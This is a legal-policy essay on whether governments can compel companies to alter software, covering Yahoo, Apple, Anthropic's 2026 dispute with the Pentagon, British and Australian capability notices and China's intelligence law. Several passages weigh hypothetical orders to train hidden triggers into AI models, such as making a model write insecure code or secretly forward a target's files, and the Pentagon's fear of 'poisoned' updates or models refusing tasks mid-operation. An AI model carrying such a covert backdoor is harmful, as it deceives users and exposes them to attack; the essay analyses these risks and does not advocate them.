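The nearest known case of a company being compelled to alter its software took place in secret. In October 2016 Reuters reported that Yahoo had built a program in 2015 to search all its users' incoming mail for information that American intelligence wanted. Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, decided to comply without involving the security team, which found the program in May 2015 and at first thought hackers had installed it. According to Reuters, the security chief, Alex Stamos, told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers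 read the stored emails, and he left the company that summer.

The New York Times gave a narrower account. Its sources said Yahoo had adapted an existing filter for spam and child abuse images to look for a digital signature linked to a foreign state-backed terrorist group. They described an individual order from the surveillance court, while Reuters' sources said the demand came under Section 702. Yahoo called the Reuters article misleading and said the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems", which left open whether it had existed in 2015.

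Nobody has published the order, so it is unclear whether the court specifically approved new software or Yahoo chose that way of complying. But if the reports are right, a secret demand led a large company to change how its service handled every customer's mail, and its own security staff did not know.

A company that hosts an AI model could face a similar demand. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, notes that the commercial version of Claude already has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time. A company with such safeguards could add another pattern to detect without retraining its model. But Yahoo's scanner copied messages without altering them, so it is a precedent for monitoring what users type, not for changing the answers they get.

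### Code as protected speech

Apple's lawyers also argued that the order violated the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. American courts have accepted for more than 20 years that computer code can be speech. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel sided with Daniel Bernstein, the mathematician who later investigated Dual_EC, in his challenge to export rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

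Code's legal protection as speech is limited because code also makes computers do things. In 2001 a New York appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the government has more freedom to regulate what a program does than what it expresses.

Apple objected to writing software that it considered dangerous. It also objected to signing the software, because the signature would mark it as approved by Apple on every iPhone. The government replied that the order concerned only what the code did, and that nobody outside Apple would need to read it. Apple's objection to signing the software is stronger than its objection to writing it, but no court ruled on either.

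An AI developer might have a better argument, because its product produces language. An order to make a model praise a government would look much like compelled speech. In 2024 the Supreme Court recognised that social media companies can be exercising free speech when they select and arrange other people's posts. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as speech. The First Amendment would offer less certain protection against an order to add a trigger that made a model write insecure code, because such a trigger is easier to describe as a mechanism than as an opinion. Users would also find it harder to notice than praise for a government.

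### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In 2026 the Pentagon publicly threatened to compel Anthropic, an AI developer, to cooperate. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, later through versions for national-security work called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do.

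In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

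The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and fulfil them ahead of other orders. It gives the government strong power over who gets a product first, but a weaker basis for changing the product. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or one from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were among those terms, and the government could have answered that the rule concerns ordinary commercial matters such as payment.

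Whether Anthropic would have had to change its software would have depended on what the Pentagon ordered. An order to supply Claude Gov without the two contractual limits would have changed only the terms of use. If the model's training had made it refuse some tasks, Anthropic would have had to train another version, which would have been compelled alteration. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has decided whether the Act authorizes such an order.

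### The designations and the two courts

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. The risk assessment came from Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

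The two laws are the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and Section 3252 of the code that governs the armed forces. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 law, so Anthropic sued there as well as in California.

The government narrowed part of its position once judges examined it. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The department later conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity.

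In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She held that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that Section 3252 covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement over contract terms. Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses.

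The D.C. Circuit had been more receptive to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing financial harm to one company against judicial interference with military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

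| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | The 2018 Act |
| Whose actions can create the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The different wording explains much of the split. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in the case, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, for good reasons or bad.

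The two courts disagreed about free speech despite considering the same events. One court, in the passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), stressed that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term. In the other, Lin stressed that nobody had called Anthropic a risk during the two years its restrictions had been in force, and that the Pentagon's own memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". That memo makes it hard to accept that speech played no part, although the refusal clearly mattered too.

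Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings favourable to the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed against the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

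### Could the developer tamper with a deployed model?

Michael's memo had warned that Claude might contain backdoors and that Anthropic could disable it or change its behaviour during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's record to explain how Anthropic could do this. Anthropic gave the Pentagon or its contractor a finished model, which then stayed fixed. The company could not access the model, alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon would test before using.

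The government changed its argument without rebutting this evidence. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the danger of updates, and government lawyers then said that their real concern was a future version that Anthropic had secretly "poisoned". Lin answered that many suppliers of defence software could slip something into an update, and that the government had no specific reason to suspect Anthropic. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

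The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to updates. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority acknowledged Anthropic's statement that it had no "remote 'kill switch'", but noted that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old models forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly during military operations. This concern applies even without sabotage, since a model could refuse a task that its developer had openly trained it to refuse.

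The two courts' views of the technology were closer than their results suggest. A developer has little control over a fixed copy on someone else's system but a great deal over the next version. Most customers are more exposed than the Pentagon was, because they use hosted models and can't test each new version before using it. The government's argument about poisoned updates would apply equally to a foreign ministry that buys an American model.

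### What an order to alter a model would need

No known American law plainly authorises a secret order to train a hidden behaviour into a model. CALEA exempts information services and does not let officials dictate designs. The Defense Production Act concerns supplying what national defence needs, so it would be a strange basis for secretly worsening a product the company sells to everyone else. Under the All Writs Act, the government would need an existing case or warrant for the order to support. It would also have to persuade a judge that the burden on the company was reasonable and that Congress had not already withheld the power.

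The assistance clauses in surveillance law give the government its best argument for forcing a company to change its software, but only if the change helps collect communications. An order to copy a target's prompts would easily qualify. An order to make a model with internet access secretly forward a target's files might qualify if a judge read "assistance" broadly. An order to add a trigger that inserts security holes into software would be hard to justify under these clauses, because the trigger would prepare for later hacking without collecting anything itself.

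The number of people affected would also matter. Apple could have tied its software to one iPhone's serial number. A behaviour trained into open weights would reach everyone who downloaded them, including Americans and federal agencies, and the developer could not recall the copies. That would make it much harder for the government to claim minimal interference or a reasonable burden. With a hosted model, the company could send only one customer's requests to an altered version, which would resemble the Apple order much more closely.

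A developer that received such an order would have serious arguments against it, but it might have to make them in secret, without involving its customers or outside experts. The Yahoo reports suggest that some companies would comply without contesting the order.

### Cooperation without an order

The government does not need any of these powers if a company agrees to help. RSA and Juniper both adopted Dual_EC without any known legal order. An AI developer could also agree to change its software under a contract or after an informal request, and no judge would then have to decide whether the government could have compelled the change.

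Officials can also make refusal expensive. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. In her dissent at the D.C. Circuit, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk being designated a security threat.

Hegseth's demand was public, and it would have removed restrictions on the Pentagon's own use without hiding anything from other customers. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning would not easily cover a company that refused to sabotage products it sells abroad, because that refusal would take nothing away from the Pentagon's systems. Still, a company that depends on government contracts might not want to argue that in court. If it promised customers that its software had no hidden changes and then agreed to make one, it could face legal action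 for deceiving them, but only if the change were discovered.

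## Technical capability notices in Britain and Australia, 2016 to 2026

In 2016, American prosecutors had to rely on a law from 1789 when they wanted Apple to write software for the FBI. Britain and Australia have since written the power to compel such help into statute. Each government can issue a technical capability notice, a secret order that obliges a company to build or keep the ability to assist the authorities. Many of the companies that can receive these notices are American, so either government could order changes to an American product.

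### What a British notice can require

The British power comes from Section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* and took effect in March 2018. The Home Secretary can give a notice to a postal or telecommunications operator, or to a company that plans to become one. The notice ensures that the company will be able to comply when a warrant arrives. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) points out that the notice doesn't authorise surveillance by itself.

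*The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* list the obligations that a notice can impose. A telecommunications company may have to:

- intercept a customer's messages and hand them over within one working day of receiving a warrant
- be able to intercept as many as 1 in 10,000 of its British customers at once, which for a service with 30 million would mean 3,000 people
- remove encryption that it applied itself, where "reasonably practicable"
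- modify its systems, or develop new ones, to make all this possible
- help the authorities hack into equipment to obtain information
- tell the Home Secretary about planned changes and new services.

*Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the same Act sets out the procedure. The Home Secretary must first consult the company and consider the likely benefits, the number of users, the cost and whether the demand is technically feasible. A Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must then approve the notice. The commissioner reviews whether it is necessary and proportionate under the principles of judicial review, which means checking the Home Secretary's reasoning more than deciding the matter afresh. If the commissioner refuses, the Home Secretary can ask the head commissioner to approve the notice.

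A company that receives a notice must obey it, and neither the company nor its staff may reveal the notice's existence without the Home Secretary's permission. The company can send the notice back for review, in which a technical board considers feasibility and cost and a commissioner considers proportionality. The Home Secretary then decides, subject to the head commissioner's approval. After that, the company can go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance.

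Britain can give notices to foreign companies and require them to act outside the country. British courts can enforce a notice against an overseas company if the notice concerns intercepting messages or obtaining records about them, but the Act does not extend this to notices about hacking into equipment.

The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* gave the government two new powers. A company contesting a notice still doesn't have to comply during the review, but it can no longer make changes to its service that would reduce its ability to help. The Home Secretary can also order a company that has assisted with warrants before to give warning of specified changes, such as new encryption. This order is also secret and doesn't need a commissioner's approval. In the companies' favour, notices now expire after two years unless the Home Secretary renews them with a commissioner's consent.

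### Apple and Advanced Data Protection

Apple encrypts what customers store in iCloud, its online storage service, but normally holds the keys and can unlock the data in response to a warrant. Customers who turn on an optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, hold the keys to their backups, photos and notes only on their own devices. Apple then cannot unlock that data, but it still holds the keys to their iCloud mail, contacts and calendars.

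On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had served Apple with a notice in January. The tribunal judgment in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025) summarises the article, which said the notice demanded a "blanket" ability to view fully encrypted material and had no known precedent in a major democracy. Later that month Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain. It said existing British users would eventually have to turn it off, but had apparently not set a deadline by November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

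Apple's move probably satisfied the government regarding British customers, since Apple could read their data again, but it did not affect accounts elsewhere. A court filing from August 2025 described the notice as covering iCloud users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. This description is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the tribunal planned to hear the case on "assumed facts", which neither side had confirmed.

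The US government objected strongly. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, wrote to two members of Congress of her "grave concern" that adversaries could exploit such an opening. President Trump, after meeting the British prime minister, compared the demand to "something, you know, that you hear about with China". A data-sharing agreement between the two countries forbids each from intentionally targeting the other's citizens (Martin, 2026, *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*).

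In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported on 1 October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, limited to British users, and that the Trump administration was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw it. If that is right, the pressure protected Americans but left British customers subject to an order. It may not have protected all Americans either. Privacy International asks in *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* whether a "British user" is a citizen, a resident or anyone who happens to be in the country.

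Apple says it has never built a backdoor or master key and never will. Its conduct in Britain is consistent with that, because it openly withdrew the feature instead of continuing to offer it while secretly keeping the keys. British customers could therefore see that they had lost protection. A company with less to lose from a broken promise, or one whose notice ruled out withdrawal, could have built a backdoor, and the secrecy rule would have stopped it from warning anyone.

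### The judgment of 19 November 2026

Apple challenged the first notice in early 2025. The government asked the tribunal to keep the hearing off its public list. Singh and Johnson refused, calling an entirely secret hearing "a truly extraordinary step", and in April 2025 they also allowed publication of Apple's name and the subject of the case. That October the tribunal dismissed the claim because of a "change in circumstances", presumably the replacement of the notice. Apple brought a second claim in July 2026, which the press reported in August. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty and two individuals have their own claim.

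The government still would not say whether there was a notice, arguing that an official answer would damage national security. The tribunal heard that argument on 17 September in three stages, according to the judges' ruling (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). Everyone attended the first stage, the campaigners had to leave for the second, and Apple had to leave for the third. A lawyer appointed to assist the tribunal argued in the interests of whoever was excluded.

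On 19 November the judges rejected the government's argument and stated publicly that the Home Secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice. According to Keenan and Basri, no British court had ever confirmed the existence of a specific surveillance-related order against the government's wishes.

The government lost largely because of its own conduct. Its witness said that ministers and officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" any notice, yet newspapers had cited government sources confirming one. *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (Administrative Court Blog, 2026) recounts that the Home Office said it had investigated and found no source, but gave no details. The judges inferred that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised the briefings. The government had also let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice-president, while reportedly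 forbidding it to discuss the matter further with Congress. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the judges noted anyone could find out whether a notice existed by asking Google's chatbot.

The ruling confirms only that a notice exists. The notice's terms remain secret. The judges accepted that publishing all the material would harm national security, but left open whether some details could be published. They did not decide whether the notice is lawful. Carmichael and colleagues report that a full hearing planned for December 2026 had become impractical and that the parties were aiming for the first half of 2027.

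Apple has five grounds of challenge, and the tribunal can hear two of them entirely in public. These are whether the power extends to interception outside Britain, and whether the government can use it to regulate the security that a company offers its customers. If Apple won on the second ground, the power would be much weaker, because a company could then design a service it cannot read and tell the authorities that it cannot. But the tribunal may never rule, because the government can still withdraw the notice or settle. Apple's earlier claim ended without a decision.

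### Australia's three kinds of request and notice

Australia's parliament passed the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access) Act in December 2018. It covers foreign companies with users in Australia and gives the authorities three ways to seek help.

| | Who issues it | Must the company comply? | What it can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance request | The head of a police or intelligence agency | No | Existing or new capabilities |
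| Technical assistance notice | The head of a police agency or of ASIO, the domestic intelligence service | Yes | Help the company can already give |
| Technical capability notice | The Attorney-General, with the communications minister's approval | Yes | New capabilities |

No judge has to approve any of these, although the authorities still need a warrant for anything that would normally require one. A company facing a capability notice can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge. The Attorney-General must consider the assessment but need not follow it. Unauthorised disclosure can lead to five years in prison. In 2020 James Renwick, then the official reviewer of Australia's security laws, recommended that an independent body with technical expertise approve the compulsory notices, citing the British system as a model.

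Under Australian law, unlike the British Act, the authorities cannot ask or require a company to build a "systemic weakness" into its products, or stop it from fixing one. The ban covers a new ability to decrypt messages and anything that weakens encryption generally. On its face, that rules out a demand like the one Apple reportedly received from Britain.

The argument is over the word "systemic", which the Act defines as affecting "a whole class of technology" without defining a class. The definition excludes a weakness that a company introduces selectively into technology connected with a particular person. Even a selective weakness is unlawful if it is likely to jeopardise other people's data, which the Act takes to mean creating a material risk that unauthorised people could access it.

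Suppose the police want a messaging company to secretly add a participant to one suspect's chats. The government could say that this affects only one account. Engineers would answer that every copy of the app relies on the company's list of participants, so the company must build a way to falsify that list that would work on any user. The FBI's demand for special iPhone software raised a similar disagreement. Apple called the Australian bill "dangerously ambiguous" in 2018. The second half of the definition gives companies a decent argument, but an official first decides whether a risk is material, and the company must contest that decision while bound to secrecy.

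Official reports show that Australian police used voluntary requests at first, making seven technical assistance requests between December 2018 and June 2019 and 11 in the following year. The reports record no compulsory notices in those periods, including technical capability notices. These counts leave out ASIO, which reports its figures to the government in a classified annex. They also don't show how often a company agreed to a request because it knew an order could follow.

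### The case for the powers, and the reply

The British government argues that a judge can already authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that online storage should be no different. Its spokesperson, quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), said that officials never have direct access to a company's systems. The spokesperson added that Apple had been helping the police lawfully for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". Police forces also say that they cannot find child abuse images on Apple's servers if Apple cannot read the files stored there.

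In 2018, two senior technical officials at GCHQ made the better argument that if companies can't help, the authorities will hack suspects' devices instead, which requires unfixed software flaws. EternalBlue, the Windows flaw that the NSA kept secret for more than five years, shows how leaving flaws unfixed can harm everyone else.

Privacy International replies that weakening encryption for some users creates openings that hostile hackers will find, and encourages other governments to make the same demand. The first point is strongest against a new, secret means of access, and weaker against ordinary iCloud storage, where Apple already holds the keys and millions of people accept the risk. Even so, a store of keys is a target, as the Chinese group Salt Typhoon's theft of American wiretap data suggests. The second point is hard to answer, because a company that redesigns a product for the British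 government will struggle to tell the Chinese government that the same change is impossible.

The word "maintain" also obscures the main difficulty, which is that Apple had already given up the ability to read data in accounts with Advanced Data Protection. Requiring Apple to restore that ability is compelled alteration, because Apple would have to change the product.

### Whether a notice could reach an AI model

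No technical capability notice to an AI developer is publicly known in either country, and no court has considered one, so the analysis below is an interpretation of the statutes.

The British definitions would cover most hosted models. A telecommunications service includes one that helps people create, manage or store communications sent over a network. A "communication" can be data of any description and can pass between a person and a thing, so a prompt typed into a chatbot easily qualifies, and the American argument over whether a machine counts as the other party does not arise. A company based abroad is covered if it offers the service to people in Britain.

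The most obvious notice would require an AI company to copy a named customer's prompts and replies when it receives a warrant. Most providers could do this with little redesign, since their servers handle readable text. The notice would matter more to a service designed to prevent its operator from reading prompts, as Apple has tried to do with its Private Cloud Compute servers. The Home Secretary could treat that design much like Advanced Data Protection, so Apple's second ground of challenge also matters for AI.

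Changing what a model does is harder to fit into the Act, but not impossible. A British notice must help the authorities carry out warrants, so it could not require a model to praise the government or give a customer bad advice. For hacking warrants, however, the 2018 regulations allow a notice to require the capability to interfere with equipment to obtain information. Officials could argue that this includes making a model forward a target's files, or write code with a security hole for them to use later. American assistance clauses are unlikely to cover inserting such a hole. British courts could not enforce this kind of notice against a company in San Francisco, though.

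A separate British order, the national security notice, is vaguer still. It can require an operator in Britain to take whatever steps the Home Secretary considers necessary for national security, including helping an intelligence service to work "more securely or more effectively". A Judicial Commissioner must approve it, and its main purpose cannot be something that needs a warrant. It does not apply to operators outside Britain, but foreign companies with operations there might be less sure whether it applies to them.

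Australia's Act covers more providers than Britain's but sets stricter limits on what they can be made to do. It applies to anyone who provides an electronic service to users in Australia, or who develops software for use with such a service. That clearly includes providers of hosted models and might include the developer of an open-weight model that Australian services use. The kinds of help listed in the Act include modifying or substituting a service and concealing that this has happened.

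The ban on systemic weaknesses should protect open weights, because a trigger in a published file would affect everyone who downloads it. A hosted model altered for only one suspect looks very much like a weakness "selectively introduced" for a particular person, which the Act permits if it puts nobody else's information at material risk. If the altered model wrote insecure code that the suspect sold to other people, the alteration would probably fail that test.

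## China's National Intelligence Law compared with American powers, 2017 to 2026

On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security told civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. The order also covers other companies' services that run on DeepSeek's models, according to Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026). Woollacott's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the department cited data protection and the risk of malware. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026).

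Much of the suspicion behind such orders goes back to a Chinese statute of June 2017, which people often summarise as a duty on every Chinese company to spy. The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) is short and vague, and four of its 32 articles matter most here:

- Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep any intelligence secrets they learn.
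- Article 8 tells the intelligence agencies to act lawfully, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organisations.
- Article 10 lets the agencies use whatever methods their work needs, in China and abroad.
- Article 14 lets them demand the help that Article 7 describes.

Officers can also enter restricted places, examine files, requisition communications equipment and buildings, and install equipment of their own. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention or a criminal charge. The law gives people a right to complain about abuses. It does not mention changing a product.

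### A duty on every company

Tanner (2017) set out the more alarming interpretation in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, published within a month of the law's passage. China's Counterespionage Law of 2014 had obliged citizens and companies to help stop foreign spies. Tanner argued that the new law moved from defence to offence by obliging them to help Chinese agencies collect intelligence.

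Tanner's case rests largely on what the law leaves undefined. It does not define "intelligence", and it ties intelligence work to President Xi Jinping's idea of "overall" national security, which includes economic, technological and cultural matters. It also does not distinguish obstructing an officer from failing to help, so a company that politely declined might be breaking the law. It has no procedure for suspending an improper demand while a company contests it. A May 2017 draft explicitly named enterprises among those required to help. The final version refers only to "organisations", but Tanner doubted this would protect companies much, because officers could approach their employees as individuals.

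The duty may also reach foreign companies in China, because Article 7 does not specify Chinese organisations. The American counterintelligence agency NCSC (2023) warned that Chinese security laws might compel the Chinese employees of American firms to assist with intelligence work. An American developer with engineers in Beijing therefore faces some of the same risk as a Chinese developer.

Others have stated the duty more strongly. The Strategist's *Much ado about Huawei (part 2)* finds "a direct obligation" on any Chinese company to assist the intelligence services, but concedes that the law is ambiguous. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes the law as an announcement that Beijing would compel its citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world. That description goes well beyond the text, which requires help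 with the agencies' work but does not order anyone to steal secrets.

### A text that may add little

Jeremy Daum, who founded the translation site China Law Translate, argued in 2024 that nobody can be sure Article 7 was meant to make people gather or share information. The article sets no penalty, and the penalties elsewhere in the law apply only to obstruction. Its phrase "in accordance with law" could make other statutes apply, including China's 2021 personal data law. Daum thought Article 11 best indicates what "intelligence work" means. It directs the agencies to collect information on foreign-backed conduct that endangers China's security or interests, which sounds more like counterintelligence than stealing trade secrets.

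Article 11 may not be much of a limit, however. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, from the Government of Canada, notes that the article could be read as covering only terrorists, spies and dissidents, but that Chinese regulations of December 2017 interpret threats to security far more broadly and include "fabricating or distorting facts" among them.

Although Daum interpreted the law more narrowly, he concluded that its wording hardly matters, because a company would struggle to refuse a direct request from the security services. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, reached a similar conclusion. He told Reynolds, in *US Legal Expert*, that China's courts "are an arm of the state." If the courts answer to the Communist Party, statutory limits do not bind the party.

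Two events from years before the 2017 law support Daum and Clarke. In 2005 a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison after Yahoo gave the authorities information about his emails. In 2012 the House intelligence committee concluded that Chinese law would apparently oblige Huawei and ZTE to cooperate with any government request to use their systems maliciously.

Some of the strongest warnings about Chinese companies do not depend on Article 7 either. The Jamestown Foundation (2024) argued that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has no practical way, "legal or otherwise", to resist the party, and noted that the company has its own party committee. Williams (2020), in *Beyond Huawei and TikTok*, thought it inconceivable that a Chinese company could meaningfully resist a request for data or for help with intelligence work. He argued that even a company that wanted to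 be independent had no credible way to prove that it was.

For a foreign customer, the two interpretations differ mainly in what could restore trust. If Article 7 created the problem, China could fix it by amending the article. If Daum and Clarke are right, neither an amendment nor a good legal opinion would change much.

### The denials from Beijing and Huawei

The Chinese government denies that it makes companies spy abroad. In March 2019 the vice-minister of foreign affairs, Zhang Yesui, accepted that organisations had to assist intelligence work but said that China asks its companies to obey local law when they operate overseas. Li Keqiang, then premier, went further, saying that the government "did not and will not" ask companies to spy on other countries. His statement is hard to test, because a government that made such requests would have good reason to deny them and would probably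 forbid the companies to contradict it.

Huawei made a more detailed case in a 37-page opinion, which it commissioned from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun and sent to American regulators in May 2018. Yang (2019) put the opinion's main claims to other lawyers in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor. Lester Ross, an American lawyer in Beijing, called this "disingenuous" because it avoided the question of what Huawei's duty to cooperate includes. Zhong Lun also argued that Huawei's foreign subsidiaries fall outside the law. Clarke answered that the authorities can instruct the Chinese parent, which can instruct the subsidiary.

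Huawei told Britain's parliament that the London law firm Clifford Chance had reviewed the opinion. But Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* found that Clifford Chance was not authorised to advise on Chinese law and had said so in a disclaimer to its review.

Huawei later submitted a rebuttal of Clarke. The rebuttal argued that a company could sue the Chinese government for ordering it to install spyware, and cited millions of cases in which companies had challenged official decisions. Those cases show that Chinese courts hear complaints against officials, but the rebuttal gave no example involving an intelligence agency. A partner at a Chinese law firm told Yang that China "does not have such a litigation path". Yang found no public example of a company refusing this kind of request, except by leaving the country.

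Zhong Lun is probably right that no published Chinese law explicitly authorises an order to install a backdoor. The same is roughly true in the United States, but American companies have been able to argue the point in court, where judges sometimes rule against the government.

### Two days to report a flaw

A much more specific rule, in force since September 2021, requires companies doing business in China to report software flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them, often before a fix exists. Researchers may not publish a flaw before there is a patch unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not publish code that shows how to exploit it.

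The ministry does not keep the reports to itself. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, traced the route from the company to the intelligence services:

1. The ministry passes reports to China's police ministry and to CNCERT/CC, a team that handles computer emergencies.
2. CNCERT/CC runs its own database of flaws and gives partner organisations access.
3. Those partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and Topsec, a military contractor connected with the hacking of the American health insurer Anthem.

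Regulators have enforced the rule against a large company. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a program that runs inside many other products, and told its maintainers. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not reported the flaw to it.

Intelligence officers can therefore see the reports, but the evidence that hackers use them is circumstantial. Microsoft saw Chinese groups exploit more previously unknown flaws after the rule began and called the rule a "likely" cause, though it had less than a year of data. CNCERT/CC's database used to publish a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, but in 2022 it published ten. The drop suggests that the ministry was not passing reports to the manufacturers, because the flaws should have appeared in the database once patches came out. One foreign company that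 obeyed the rule told Cary and Del Rosso that it received nothing about its own products in return.

Better evidence comes from an older database, which the Ministry of State Security runs itself. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that it was slow to publish the most serious flaws, probably because state hackers were using them. The ministry then removed the historical data from its website. By 2023 the database had 151 member companies, which together had to supply at least 1,955 flaws a year to keep their membership. Cary and Del Rosso calculated the 1,955 figure from the database's membership requirements, though people sometimes wrongly attribute it to the separate 2021 rule.

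The 2021 rule could also improve China's defences, because security companies with access to the reports could learn to recognise an attack before a patch was ready. But a 2020 study by the security company Mandiant found that companies fixed flaws in nine days on average, which leaves a government little time to protect anyone before the patch.

The United States also exploits unfixed software flaws, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. In 2013 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was giving American intelligence agencies details of bugs before releasing patches. Microsoft did this voluntarily, and no American law generally requires companies to tell the government about every flaw they find. A foreign company that obeys China's rule may be telling Chinese intelligence how to attack its customers in its own country, although obeying the rule adds nothing to the product.

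### Four countries compared

The table compares the National Intelligence Law with the main American, British and Australian powers to order companies to help.

| | China | United States | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can receive an order? | Any organisation or citizen | Communications and computing services under Section 702; other companies under court orders | Telecommunications operators, which includes most online services | Anyone who provides an electronic service to users in Australia, or develops software for one |
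| Can it require a company to alter a product? | The law does not say | Unsettled | Yes | Yes, but not to create a "systemic weakness" |
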